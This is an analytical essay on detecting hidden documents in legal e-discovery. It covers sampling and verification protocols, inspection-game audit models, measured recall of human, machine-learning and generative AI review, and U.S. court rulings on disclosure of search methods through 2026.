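| 0 | 100% | 63 |
| 5 | 90% | 384 |
| 10 | 80% | 705 |

With only ten awkward documents in a thousand, the guarantee already allows the producing party to hide a fifth of the responsive documents, while the limit on disclosure covers about three quarters of the rest. These are worst cases, and typical results should be better. But a party can most safely hide documents far below the cutoff. A single responsive email ranked 900th has only a 1% chance of being found.

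The paper also models a self-interested producing party, assuming that hiding one responsive document is worth as much to the party as keeping some fixed number of non-responsive ones private. If that number is small enough, the party's best choice is to report honestly every responsive document above the best cutoff. In a batch with 50 responsive documents and 950 others, the number would have to be below 19. A number that low is plausible for routine emails, but a company would reveal thousands of non-responsive documents to hide one message that could lose it the case.

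In the more lenient version, the producing party reports only a cutoff and labels only the documents above it. The requesting party still reads a sample from below the cutoff, but it gets the whole batch as a penalty only if the sample contains enough responsive documents to show that a lower cutoff would have been better.

### The test on two TREC matters

Dong and colleagues tested both versions on a collection of 723,537 documents from the 2009 Legal Track of TREC, a series of search evaluations. One request concerned a company's prepay transactions and had 2,154 responsive documents. The other had 8,734 responsive documents and concerned transactions that the company described as compliant with certain accounting standards. The search ran for up to 30 rounds of 1,000 documents. For comparison, they also ran a search in which the requesting party read every document its opponent labeled.

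The stricter version had the same recall as this full-disclosure search and revealed up to 50% fewer non-responsive documents. The lenient version revealed up to 75% fewer, and its recall was at most 10% lower. These reductions are large, but they are measured against a very intrusive search, which would have revealed at least 27,846 non-responsive documents after 30 rounds on the first request. A 75% reduction would still leave about 7,000, far more than the few dozen documents a requesting party sees under the *Broiler Chicken* protocol.

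The researchers suspect that nobody can reduce this much further. On simulated data with a clean boundary, the critical points protocol revealed about 7% of the non-responsive documents, compared with about 20% for the lenient version on the first TREC request. The comparison is only suggestive because the simulated data had 100 dimensions, while the real documents had hundreds of thousands, too many for the critical points calculation.

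In every run, the simulated producing party told the truth, so the test measured how much privacy and recall an honest party would give up, not how often the protocol would catch a dishonest one. The theorems cover dishonest parties, but only within a single batch, and the paper gives no guarantee for the search as a whole.

A dishonest party could exploit the gap between batches. If a few false labels go undetected in an early round, similar documents may then rank too low to enter any later batch. In the TREC test, almost 694,000 documents never entered a batch, so nobody labeled them and they form a null set like any other.

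### Verifying with data of one's own

A neighboring field has stronger results because it gives the checker more to work with. In 2021, according to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalized the problem of checking an untrusted party's machine learning as PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. A verifier with little computing power gets help finding a good classifier from a powerful prover that it does not trust. In the definition that *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) uses, the aim is for the verifier to need fewer labeled examples than it would need to learn the classifier alone.

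The task is easy if a perfect classifier exists. The prover sends a classifier, and the verifier tests it on fresh random examples. A few hundred examples will usually expose a classifier that is wrong on 1% of them, however complicated it is. If no classifier is perfect, the verifier also needs to know whether a better one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues found that the prover's help greatly reduces the labeling needed for some problems but not at all for others.

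Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan note that the verifier in these results can draw its own labeled examples. A requesting party, however, sees only what its opponent or the neutral party sends. If the requesting party could draw random documents from the null set and label them, it would already be the independent reader that the sampling protocols lack.

### What the neutral party holds

Both e-discovery protocols require the producing party to give the neutral party every document. The 2022 paper presents this as milder than the current duty to hand over the relevant ones, because it leaves no room for judgment. A lawyer who must hand over everything cannot explain a missing email by saying it seemed irrelevant. This argument is persuasive for email on a hosted server, where the host already has a copy, but less so for text messages, personal accounts and files deleted before the lawsuit.

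Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, likewise warned that a party facing a weapons inspection may tamper with the population before the inspector draws a sample. The 2022 paper notes that secure multi-party computation, which lets parties calculate a result jointly without showing each other their data, can often replace a trusted third party. But cryptography does not solve the tampering problem, because the calculation uses whatever data each side chooses to enter. The 2024 paper also sets privileged documents aside, and if the producing party decides which ones are privileged, it can hide documents by labeling them privileged.

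The neutral party cannot judge relevance in either protocol, so every disagreement goes to a court. There could be many disputes, since even competent reviewers often disagree. The producing party's honest mistake about document 8 would also leak all ten documents, just as a lie would.

The requesting party also has a reason to dispute labels. If it persuades the court that document 7 is responsive, no confirmed non-responsive document remains, and everything is again disclosed. A judge would therefore have to rule on the most arguable documents in the case, and much would depend on each ruling.

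### A language model as the neutral reader

The 2022 paper considered and rejected a simpler arrangement, in which the requesting party would give the neutral party a classifier, and the neutral party would run it on every document, check the results with the producing party and pass them on. The paper rejected this because the requesting party could not turn its idea of responsiveness into something a machine could run, at least not without example documents that only its opponent had. The paper also did not assume that the neutral party could perform "non-mechanical tasks".

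Language models weaken this objection considerably. A requesting party can write a prompt of the kind used in generative AI review without seeing any of the documents. A neutral party could then run it on the entire collection, including everything the producing party's search excluded. The model would classify each document by its contents, whether or not a flat boundary fitted the labels. It could flag document 3 even if documents 4 to 7 were irrelevant.

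This would be most useful for finding rare documents. Suppose a party has hidden ten responsive documents in a null set of 850,000. A random sample of 2,000 would almost certainly miss them all. A model that recognizes 90% of responsive documents would find about nine. But if it also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, somebody would have to read about 8,500 false alarms. If the requesting party read them, it would see more non-responsive documents than in the TREC test. A human expert working for the neutral party could read them instead, for about $42,500 at MSL's rate of $5 per document.

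The two sides would probably argue about the prompt as they now argue about keywords. A requesting party could write a prompt broad enough to search its opponent's files for anything embarrassing, so the producing party would need a chance to object.

The model's mistakes would also be systematic. It might miss every email that depends on a private code word or a conversation held elsewhere, and running it again would not help. A producing party with access to the same model could also test its documents in advance, learn which damaging ones the model would flag, and withhold them from the neutral party. A model that can judge relevance therefore makes it harder to hide documents behind false labels, but the neutral party still has to receive the complete collection.

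### How often to audit and how much to punish

A court can also deter hiding without these protocols by ordering occasional audits and punishing any hiding they uncover. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s as "inspection games". *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject from arms control to financial auditing and environmental monitoring.

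In the simplest version, a producing party gains g if it hides documents and nobody finds out. An audit takes place with probability q and detects the hiding with probability β. A party that is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty F. Its expected return from hiding is (1 − qβ)g − qβF, which falls to zero when

q = g / (β(g + F)).

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same formula for the inspection rate in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 8, auditing 21% of searches is enough if an audit detects hiding 95% of the time. If it detects hiding only 26% of the time, 77% of searches must be audited. These detection rates are the chances that an independent reader of 300 excluded documents finds a responsive one when 1% or 0.1% of the excluded documents are responsive.

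When the detection chance falls below g/(g + F), here 20%, hiding pays even if every search faces an audit. Only a heavier penalty can then deter it:

| Chance that an audit detects hiding | Share of searches to audit if the penalty is 8 | Smallest penalty that deters if every search faces an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 0.1 |
| 26% | 77% | 5.7 |
| 3% | No share is enough | 65 |
| 0.35% | No share is enough | 570 |

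The last row corresponds to ten hidden documents among 850,000 and an audit that reads 300. In an example from Gelbach and Kobayashi, a plaintiff sues for $100,000, and extensive discovery would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 75%. The documents are worth $25,000 to the plaintiff, and a defendant that hid them would save the same amount. If the audit had a 26% chance of detecting this, a penalty of about $71,000 would deter it. If the chance were 0.35%, the penalty would have to be about $7 million, or 70 times the amount in dispute. Penalties can deter a party from hiding thousands of documents, but deterring it from hiding a handful requires an audit that is better at finding them.

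### Who decides whether to audit

The formula assumes that someone will carry out the audits. If the requesting party decides whether to audit and pays for it, a heavier penalty may not reduce hiding at all. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the standard result for inspections that always detect violations. In equilibrium, the share of parties that cheat equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a violation. If an audit costs $5,000 and finding hidden documents is worth $25,000 to the requesting party, a fifth of producing parties will hide something, regardless of the penalty. A heavier penalty makes hiding less attractive, so requesting parties save money by auditing less, which makes hiding attractive again.

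An inspector can escape this cycle by committing to an audit rate in advance. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed this in the 1960s, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the result. The inspector announces the probability of an inspection, then decides each time using a roulette wheel or another random device that both sides can verify. The inspected party then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A judge could do the same by announcing that one search in four will be audited and holding a public draw after the documents are handed over.

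The draw has to be unpredictable. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculates that a transit system should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. Munich's figures roughly matched this, but its ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, partly because habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognize them.

Timing also matters if the producing party hands over its documents in installments. In a model that began with Dresher's work, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the inspected party can count how many have taken place. Suppose there are four installments, one audit, and a penalty four times the gain from hiding documents. By von Stengel's formula, the judge should audit the first installment with probability 1/8. If the audit remains unused, the probability rises to 1/7 for the second installment,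 1/6 for the third, and 1 for the fourth. The producing party hides nothing until the audit has taken place and then hides documents in the next installment, which it has the chance to do 3/8 of the time.

A court can avoid the problem by holding the audit after the last installment and making it cover all the excluded documents. In Dresher's model, an inspector can catch a violation only in the period when it happens, but excluded documents still exist at the end of the search unless someone has destroyed them.

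### Buying off an audit

The parties might also bargain over how much checking to do. In *Can Simple Mechanism Design Results be Used to Implement the Proportionality Standard*, Gelbach (2015) proposes that one side could pay the other to give up a discovery request while the rest of the lawsuit continues. If each side knew what the documents were worth to the other, they would make this deal whenever the search cost more than it was worth to them.

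Each side has a reason to misstate what the documents are worth. Gelbach shows that a court could design payments that make honest statements the best choice. But the court would need to know how likely each combination of valuations is, and Gelbach doubts that real courts could find this out. The design also relies on the two valuations tending to rise and fall together, which is unlikely when documents are hidden. A producing party that knows about a disastrous email would pay a lot to avoid an audit, while an opponent that has never heard of it might accept very little. The two sides would then agree to cancel the audits most likely to find something.

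Such deals also fail to account for people outside the lawsuit. In another example from Gelbach and Kobayashi, a construction company can prevent an injury worth $100,000 by spending $40,000 on safety. It expects a lawsuit over the injury to cost it $25,000 with limited discovery and $60,000 with extensive discovery, so it pays for the safety measures only if it expects extensive discovery. A judge who weighs the cost of a check only against its value to the two litigants will miss the benefit of preventing the injury. Gelbach and Kobayashi admit that the example is contrived, and the company's incentive comes more from the expense of discovery than from what discovery uncovers. A check that found hidden documents more reliably could have a similar effect at lower cost.

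### Penalties for honest mistakes

All these calculations assume that an audit never accuses an honest party. Avenhaus adds false alarms to the arms-control version of the game. Without commitment, this version has no equilibrium in which the inspected state always complies, because an inspector who expects compliance would rather skip the inspection than risk a false alarm. Commitment restores compliance, but the inspector must also choose how much evidence to require before declaring a violation. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but misses more real violations.

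This choice is harder in discovery than in most inspections, because an honest search also misses responsive documents. If an audit penalizes an honest party with probability α, the share of searches that a court must audit rises to g / (β(g + F) − αF). With a gain of 2, a penalty of 8 and a 95% chance of detecting a dishonest party, that share is 21% if audits never penalize honest parties, 36% if they penalize half of them, and 87% if they penalize nine in ten. If an audit is as likely to penalize an honest party as a dishonest one, no amount of auditing makes honesty the better choice.

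A court would be in that position if it punished any party whose null set contained a responsive document. In the earlier example with a million documents, auditing 300 excluded ones would lead to a penalty 95% of the time, even if everyone had acted in good faith. To deter hiding, the penalty would have to depend on something that distinguishes a dishonest search from an ordinary one, such as how many documents it missed, how important they were, or whether they all concerned the same subject.

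## How often honest searches miss documents

A court that wants to punish parties for hiding documents, but not for ordinary mistakes, needs to know how much an honest search misses. Researchers have measured this since 1985. For searchers with no known reason to hide anything, published estimates of recall, the share of relevant documents found, range from 15% to 100%. The figure often depends as much on who labels the test documents as on the search.

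### Searchers who believed they had found 75%

*Some Thoughts on Incentives, Rules, and Ethics* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes how, in 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron gave skilled paralegals 51 requests from a legal matter and a database of about 40,000 documents. The paralegals had to find at least 75% of the responsive documents. They ran keyword searches, read the printed results, and tried new keywords until they were satisfied that they had reached the target, but they had found 20%.

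For every 100 responsive documents they found, the lawyers would have expected to miss about 33, but they missed 400. A lawyer can therefore sincerely tell a court that a search was thorough when it missed about twelve times as many documents as the lawyer believes.

Grossman and Cormack list several weaknesses in the study. The paralegals had no way to estimate how much they had found, and probably no reward for finding more. They did not use the software's document ranking. The researchers may also have unintentionally revealed that they expected keyword search to fail. And 79% of the documents the paralegals selected were responsive, so they might have found more if someone had told them to accept more nonresponsive documents. These are good reasons to doubt that 20% is the best keyword search can do, but the paralegals' confidence was still misplaced, and many real reviewers have worked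 under the same conditions.

### Technology against manual review at TREC

The TREC Legal Track, which the U.S. standards agency NIST sponsored from 2006 to 2011, gave search teams stronger reasons to do well. For each request, teams competed to find all the responsive documents in a large collection and no others. The 2009 collection held 569,034 emails, and between 0.3% and 1.5% of them were responsive to any one request.

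Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared two of the best teams with TREC's assessors. The assessors were law students for some requests and lawyers from commercial review companies for others. Over five requests, the teams averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, while the assessors averaged 59.3% and 31.7%. The assessors missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents, depending on the request. The teams' reviewers read 1.9% of the collection on average. Nobody read all of it, so the assessors' figures are estimates of what they would have achieved by reading the whole collection.

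In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) defended manual review, although they used predictive coding in almost all their own matters. They worked for a law firm, AT&T and a consultancy. They thought others were reading too much into the comparison, which they argued did not show that models outperform lawyers or can do without them. They cited William Dimm's observation that it never measured how precise the models' selections were before people checked them. It also compared leading teams, one of them from Cormack's university, with ordinary reviewers.

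Grossman and Cormack had already conceded part of this criticism. They suggested that the assessors may have done badly because responsive documents were so rare, or because they had no particular incentive to do well, while the teams wanted to show off their methods. The criticism does not undermine their more modest conclusion that nobody should assume, without evidence, that reading every document gives a better result.

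Keeling and colleagues also reported that predictive coding missed a substantial share of the documents that lawyers later used as exhibits. If so, an honest search can miss important documents, and a missing document's importance does not prove that someone hid it. But this test favors human reviewers over predictive coding, because a document becomes an exhibit only if a lawyer has found it.

### How often reviewers agree

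Researchers usually measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both reviewers label responsive divided by the number that at least one labels responsive. Cormack and Grossman (2026) collected overlap figures from several studies in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. The last column below converts each figure into the number of documents two reviewers would share if each picked 100.

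| Who labeled the same documents | Overlap | Shared out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers in a U.S. merger inquiry and two later teams | 16% | 27 to 28 |
| Retired analysts | 30% to 35% | 46 to 52 |
| An expert and contract reviewers in the 2026 Redgrave study | 32% | 49 |
| One state archivist, on two occasions | 60% to 81% | 75 to 89 |

If two of these reviewers had each picked the same number of documents from a collection, and one's picks had been graded against the other's, measured recall would have been between 27% and 52%, even if neither had skipped a document. On the same assumption, the archivist would have scored only 75% to 89% against their own earlier labels. Picking more documents raises the score. The contract reviewers in the Redgrave study labeled many more documents responsive than the expert did, and they caught about 66% of the documents the expert had labeled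 responsive.

Whether such disagreement is error or a fair difference of opinion matters to a party accused of hiding documents. JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case* reports that most of the missed documents in the TREC comparison were plain mistakes and only 4% were arguable. Fifteen years later, Cormack and Grossman wrote that disagreement does not make either review unreasonable.

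A test during an Irish lawsuit suggests that both happen. The administrators of a defunct insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion and had more than 300 million documents to search. They spent about €3 million comparing a search tool made by Grossman and Cormack with a commercial one. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a 2024 workshop paper by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, reports how the reviewers behaved. The reviewers were barristers experienced in large reviews. They worked in pairs, received the same briefing, and each labeled a tenth of their partner's documents as well as their own.

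Paired barristers agreed on 56% to 97% of documents across twelve reviews. These percentages include documents that both barristers rejected, so they are higher than overlap figures would be. On one category of documents, the first pair agreed 89% of the time and a second pair 56%. Lawyers who knew the case well checked five of the reviews, and they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

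Partners' ratings on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "not relevant" differed by at least two points for 11% to 20% of documents, depending on the category.

Some reviewers' standards of relevance also drifted. In one four-person review, each reviewer should have marked a smaller share of documents relevant as the search ran out of relevant ones. By the 39th batch, two reviewers were marking 15% and 3% of their documents relevant and a third had finished, but the fourth was still marking 97%. Harbison and colleagues found that some reviewers who drifted had formed a broader but defensible idea of relevance, while others had fixated on certain words or lost track of a definition in their briefing notes. Comparing partners' labels exposed the drift quickly but did not stop it.

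A reviewer who gradually adopted a narrower definition of "responsive" would reject one responsive document after another, and to the requesting party this would look the same as deliberately hiding them.

### Tests of generative AI review

Many published tests of generative AI review come from companies that sell it or work with its sellers. In an early test, *Beyond the Bar* (2024), Relativity and the firm Redgrave Data gave GPT-4 the instructions that human reviewers would normally receive in a live case. GPT-4 reached 96% recall and 60% precision. In 2025, the vendor Syllo announced average recall of 97.8% over its last ten completed reviews, and estimated recall at 100% in more than four of them. Everlaw's *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data* covers 7,737 documents from four active lawsuits, but Everlaw could compare its tool directly with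 human reviewers only once, and in that comparison the tool's recall was 36% better. A vendor can choose which results to publish, and an estimate of 100% may only mean that a small sample of excluded documents contained nothing responsive.

The law firm Redgrave has published more detail. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested Relativity's aiR tool on 1,600 documents from a client's response to a regulator's subpoena. An e-discovery vendor helped, and the article does not say who paid. An advance version reported 89% recall, but the published article reports 83.9%, with 84.7% precision.

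Redgrave's lawyers first refined the prompt on batches of 50 documents. Two lawyers who had led the original review then divided the 1,600 documents between them and labeled 559 responsive. The tool had selected 554 documents, of which 469 were responsive. It had also marked 368 as borderline, including 69 responsive ones. Counting the borderline documents as selected raises recall from 84% to 96% and lowers precision from 85% to 58%, so a party could truthfully report either recall figure for the same run.

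The tool failed mostly on certain kinds of document. It read only extracted text, so it could not use a file's date or see whether someone had ticked a box. On one issue, where the evidence was mostly in spreadsheets and charts, it flagged only 13 of the 57 documents that human reviewers had tagged. The team had also removed about 6% of the documents before the test because the tool could not process them. The authors understood the model to be GPT-4o from May 2024. That model is now old, so a current tool may well do better.

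Redgrave's second study, from June 2026, is the one whose elusion test did not detect the contract reviewers' mistakes. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as responsive only if it bore on whether the company had obeyed federal rules on marketing drugs. Keeling's *Results Are In* reports that aiR found 88% of the responsive documents and took 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while 24 people using active learning found 64% in 1,123 hours. But aiR had lower precision, at 29% against 39%. Keeling, who had led the 2020 defense of human reviewers, published this summary on Relativity's website under a headline calling the study independent. The summary does not say who paid for the study. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) explains that Cimplifi, a review company, hosted the data and supplied the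 human team, whose members did not know they were in a study.

Redgrave then gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who found that the comparison was uneven. In the active learning review, a document counted as found only if a contract reviewer also labeled it responsive. The AI tool's selections faced no such check. Treating both alike removes the AI's advantage:

| Who has the final say | Recall with active learning | Recall with aiR |
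|---|---|---|
| Contract reviewers | 64% | 60% |
| The software | 97% | 88% |

Active learning had put forward about three quarters of the collection to reach the 97%, which makes that figure less impressive than it looks. Cormack and Grossman also have an interest in the outcome, since they found that their own methods did as well as aiR or better. But they are right about their main point, that no software could recover the third of the expert's documents that the contract reviewers had rejected while those reviewers had the final say.

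Newer models still miss relevant documents in some tasks. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, studied a similar task, choosing research papers for a literature review. Two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82% to 83% of 316 eligible papers. True recall may be lower, because the researchers verified eligibility only for papers that had passed an earlier screening.

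### Labels from people who know the earlier decision

All these figures depend on how people label documents, and people label differently when they know what an earlier reviewer decided. In an elusion test, reviewers see only documents the search excluded, and the search looks better when they find fewer responsive ones. Harbison and colleagues concluded that reviewers, intentionally or not, apply a stricter standard for calling a document responsive in these tests than in the review itself.

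The 2024 comparison in which elusion tests overstated recall by up to 36 percentage points also came from the Irish case. With different reviewers, the elusion test's recall estimate fell from 89% to 15% in one category and rose from 67% to 93% in another. In a third category, the two estimates were 98% and 100%, because the category's definition was ambiguous enough for reviewers to justify rejecting almost everything in the sample. The elusion tests and the fuller samples used different calculations, so the gap between their results does not isolate the effect of knowing the earlier decision.

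Redgrave's second study came closer to doing so. The expert labeled 1,000 documents blind and found 73 responsive. The researchers then returned 151 that aiR had flagged but the expert had rejected, along with the AI's reasons and citations. The expert changed ten of them to responsive. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, adds that the expert moved six more to "borderline". Cameron also points out that nobody tried to talk the expert out of a "responsive" label. No second expert judged whether the AI had corrected the first one or merely persuaded them.

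If the ten changes were right, the expert's blind labels had identified only 73 of 83 responsive documents, or 88%. The human team's recall would then be between 57% and 69%, depending on how the team had labeled those ten documents. A party could raise or lower this figure by choosing what to show its expert and which labels to reopen.

### Judging good faith from 75% recall

Honest searches often have a recall of about 75%, so missing a quarter of the relevant documents does not by itself show that a producing party acted in bad faith. The leading TREC teams averaged close to 75%, and the TREC assessors averaged well below it. The archivist would have scored about 75% against their own earlier labels in the hardest category.

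To treat missed documents as evidence of hiding, a court would also need to know how often dishonest searches miss them. These experiments can't show that, because none gave searchers damaging documents and a reason to hide them. The closest thing to a motive was wanting to pass an elusion test.

A dishonest search may look much the same. Grossman and Cormack note that a producing party's lawyers want to find harmful documents so they can prepare a defense or settle. A dishonest party may therefore search well and then mislabel a few of the documents it finds, which would barely change recall. Suppose a judge believes that one party in ten hides documents, and 75% recall is equally common among honest and dishonest parties. The chance that a party with 75% recall is hiding documents is then still one in ten. For that chance to be one in two, 75% recall would have to be nine times as common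 among dishonest parties as among honest ones.

The pattern of missed documents is more informative than the number missed. If each responsive document had an independent 25% chance of being missed, a search would miss all ten documents on a subject about once in a million times, so a gap like that probably has a common cause. Even an honest search may miss a whole subject because its documents are spreadsheets, because employees used a code word, or because one reviewer with a narrow idea of relevance received most of them. A court that finds such a cluster should ask who or what rejected the documents, and whether the same reviewer or prompt also rejected similar ones on harmless subjects.

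Another possible test is which side the missing documents would have helped. Drift, fatigue and unreadable files should make a producing party miss some of the evidence that helps it, too. In a case where half the important documents help the producing party and half hurt it, an independent reader might find eight unrelated important documents among the excluded ones. If the exclusions were honest errors, all eight would hurt the producing party only about once in 256 times. Eight copies of one email thread would count as a single miss, and the producing party's own expert could not choose the eight documents.

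## What courts have ordered when the other side asked to look

Nobody outside the producing party can look for patterns among the missed documents unless that party agrees or a judge orders it. U.S. judges have ruled on such requests since 2012 without settling on a rule. Most of the rulings come from magistrate judges, who manage discovery for the trial judge, and none binds another court. Judges have usually let the producing party choose its own method. Some have been more willing to order that party to show its opponent a few hundred excluded documents than to order it to explain how its search works. But in the summer of 2026, two judges in the same federal district responded very differently to such requests, two days apart.

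### Seed sets and training labels

The earliest requests concerned the seed set. In the 2012 sex discrimination case, MSL avoided a dispute by volunteering to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it reviewed for the seed set, relevant or not. Peck urged other lawyers at least to discuss doing the same, but did not have to decide whether a judge could require it.

Other judges had to rule on such requests, and they disagreed. In July 2012, in a suit by the Federal Housing Finance Agency against the bank HSBC, Judge Cote gave the agency access to all the seed documents, both responsive and non-responsive, except privileged ones. In 2013, Judge Miller refused a similar request from people suing Biomet, a maker of hip implants. Miller found no authority for ordering Biomet to share its seed set, but suggested that the company rethink its refusal.

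Peck returned to the subject in *Rio Tinto* in 2015 and called the decisions split. He again did not have to rule, because the two mining companies had agreed to disclose the non-privileged documents in their control sets, the random samples each would use to measure its model. Peck thought a requesting party could check a search in other ways, by estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in the production, or reviewing samples of the documents classed as non-responsive. The requesting party can do only the search for gaps without its opponent's help. Peck also cited Grossman and Cormack's view that seeing a seed set gives the requesting party "false comfort". Their concern is reasonable, since a party could show its opponent a flawless seed set and mislabel documents later in the review.

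In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), a housing discrimination case, the plaintiffs complained that the city's reviewers had labeled too many documents non-responsive and that the model had learned from those labels. They asked for samples of the rejected documents and for details of the city's process. Magistrate Judge Parker first examined the process and some of the documents privately. According to CloudNine's *Court Disagrees with Plaintiff's Contentions that Defendant's TAR Process is Defective*, Parker found no gross negligence or unreasonableness and refused to order the city to describe its process. But Parker ordered it to hand over certain documents whose responsiveness was in dispute, along with 300 more chosen at random from those it had labeled non-responsive.

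Cuthbertson Law's *Southern District Upholds City's Use of Technology Assisted Review* reports that the city had produced more than 12,500 documents, and that Parker blamed human error for the few mislabeled ones the plaintiffs had identified. In Parker's view, those errors did not show that the model was defective, but they did justify letting the plaintiffs read a sample of 300 rejected documents without first proving that the search had failed.

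### Who chooses the method

Some requesting parties have asked a judge to impose a better search method. In *Hyles v. City of New York* (S.D.N.Y. 2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use technology-assisted review (TAR), but the city preferred keywords. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck thought TAR was the best tool for most cases and would have liked the city to use it, but he ruled that a court could not force the city to do so. He reasoned that a producing party knows its own files best and that its search must be reasonable but need not be the best available.

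In *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), women challenging the fire department's physical tests for paramedics objected to the city's plan to run a model only on documents that matched agreed keywords. They wanted the model to cover the whole collection. Magistrate Judge Kim refused to order this, applying the same principle as Peck. Judges have generally accepted using keywords to narrow a collection before machine review because it saves money.

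A party can give up this freedom by promising to cooperate, as the drug maker Teva did in litigation over contaminated blood pressure medication (Schneider, 2020, *In re Valsartan, Losartan, & Irbesartan Prods. Liab. Litig*). Teva had signed a protocol, which became a court order, requiring it to consult the plaintiffs before using a model to narrow the documents it would review. The two sides negotiated keywords for months. Two weeks before its first production was due, Teva disclosed that it was using a form of continuous active learning and might leave the lowest-ranked documents unread. The plaintiffs replied that they would never have accepted such narrow keywords if they had known a second filter would follow.

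The parties almost agreed on a new protocol in August 2020. But Teva refused to let the court enter it as an order or to let the plaintiffs read 5,000 documents that its model had excluded. It said it would review everything by hand instead.

Teva then tested the model without telling the plaintiffs. Its lawyers spent 331 hours reading a random sample of 15,000 excluded documents from its most important custodians and labeled 109 of them responsive, an elusion rate of 0.73%. Teva reported that nearly all of the 109 were either marginal or duplicates of documents it had already produced. Based on these results, it asked for permission to leave the other excluded documents unread. Grossman, who had helped design the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, supported Teva as its paid consultant.

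The sample was large, and an honest party could reasonably have relied on it. But at Teva's own rate, about 1,900 of the 260,375 unreviewed documents from those custodians would have been responsive. The plaintiffs also had no way to check the labels on the 14,891 documents that Teva's lawyers had rejected.

Schneider refused permission without deciding whether the model worked. Because Teva had promised to work out its method with the plaintiffs, it could not present them with a finished method and a test it had excluded them from. Schneider ordered Teva to use the protocol the two sides had negotiated over the summer, but refused the plaintiffs' requests to make Teva hand over all the excluded documents, review them all by hand or pay sanctions.

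The closest precedent, in Schneider's view, was *Progressive Casualty v. Delaney* (2014), in which an insurer agreed to search by keyword and then switched to predictive coding when manual review became too expensive. The judge ordered the insurer to produce every document that matched the keywords, after filtering out the privileged ones. This remedy leaves no responsiveness labels to falsify, but the other side also receives every irrelevant document that contains a keyword.

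Both rulings depended on a broken agreement. A party that had promised nothing could have done what Teva did and relied on *Hyles*.

### A sample of what the keywords left out

In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), an antitrust case over the price of a drug, the parties had agreed to search by keyword. The plaintiffs also wanted a random sample of the documents that no keyword matched. The defendants objected that the sample would be disproportionate and that the plaintiffs had given no good reason for it. Magistrate Judge Johnston ordered the sample, at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, which means reading about 2,400 documents.

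Johnston reasoned that sampling the excluded documents is an ordinary way to check whether a search worked, and that the defendants had offered no evidence that it would cost too much. The plaintiffs did not need to show that anything was missing, so the burden fell on the party that held the information. The sample also covered documents removed by keywords, which the *Broiler Chicken* sample leaves out. It did not solve the problem of dishonest labels, and a sample of 2,400 can only roughly estimate how many responsive documents the keywords missed.

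### LinkedIn and Uber in the summer of 2026

The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* allege that LinkedIn monopolized professional social networking and overcharged its Premium subscribers. In May 2026, the company gave them 25 search strings that it would use to cull the files of 19 custodians. It would then run Relativity's aiR tool on the remaining 204,444 documents. When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn said that it had used no training set, that the tool would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category. DLA Piper (2026), in an analysis that Peck co-wrote after leaving the bench, called the court's ruling the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that decision-making role. But as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out, the plaintiffs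 never challenged the tool's role, so the judge did not have to rule on it.

The plaintiffs asked the court to ban the keyword cull and to make LinkedIn run the tool on all 19 custodians' files and disclose figures including the elusion estimate, the error rate and the number of people checking the results. Magistrate Judge Beeler refused all of it in an order signed on June 30. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reproduces much of the reasoning. Beeler declined to ban the cull because the plaintiffs had not argued that any of the 25 strings was too narrow, and because without the strings LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes of data. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the plaintiffs return to court if they could not agree. LinkedIn did not have to disclose the figures because,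 Beeler held, the parties' existing protocol required it to disclose only that it was using TAR, and the plaintiffs had shown no "specific deficiency" in the production, having pointed only to the number of documents under review.

Two days later, Magistrate Judge Hixson ruled in the FTC's case against Uber. The FTC, the U.S. consumer protection agency, accuses the company of charging people for subscriptions without their consent and making it hard to cancel. The agency already had reasons to distrust Uber's document production. In March, it complained that Uber had produced only 72 documents, according to *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight* (Atkins, 2026). Law360's *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight* reports that in June a magistrate judge found Uber had been continuously violating an April deadline for handing over data.

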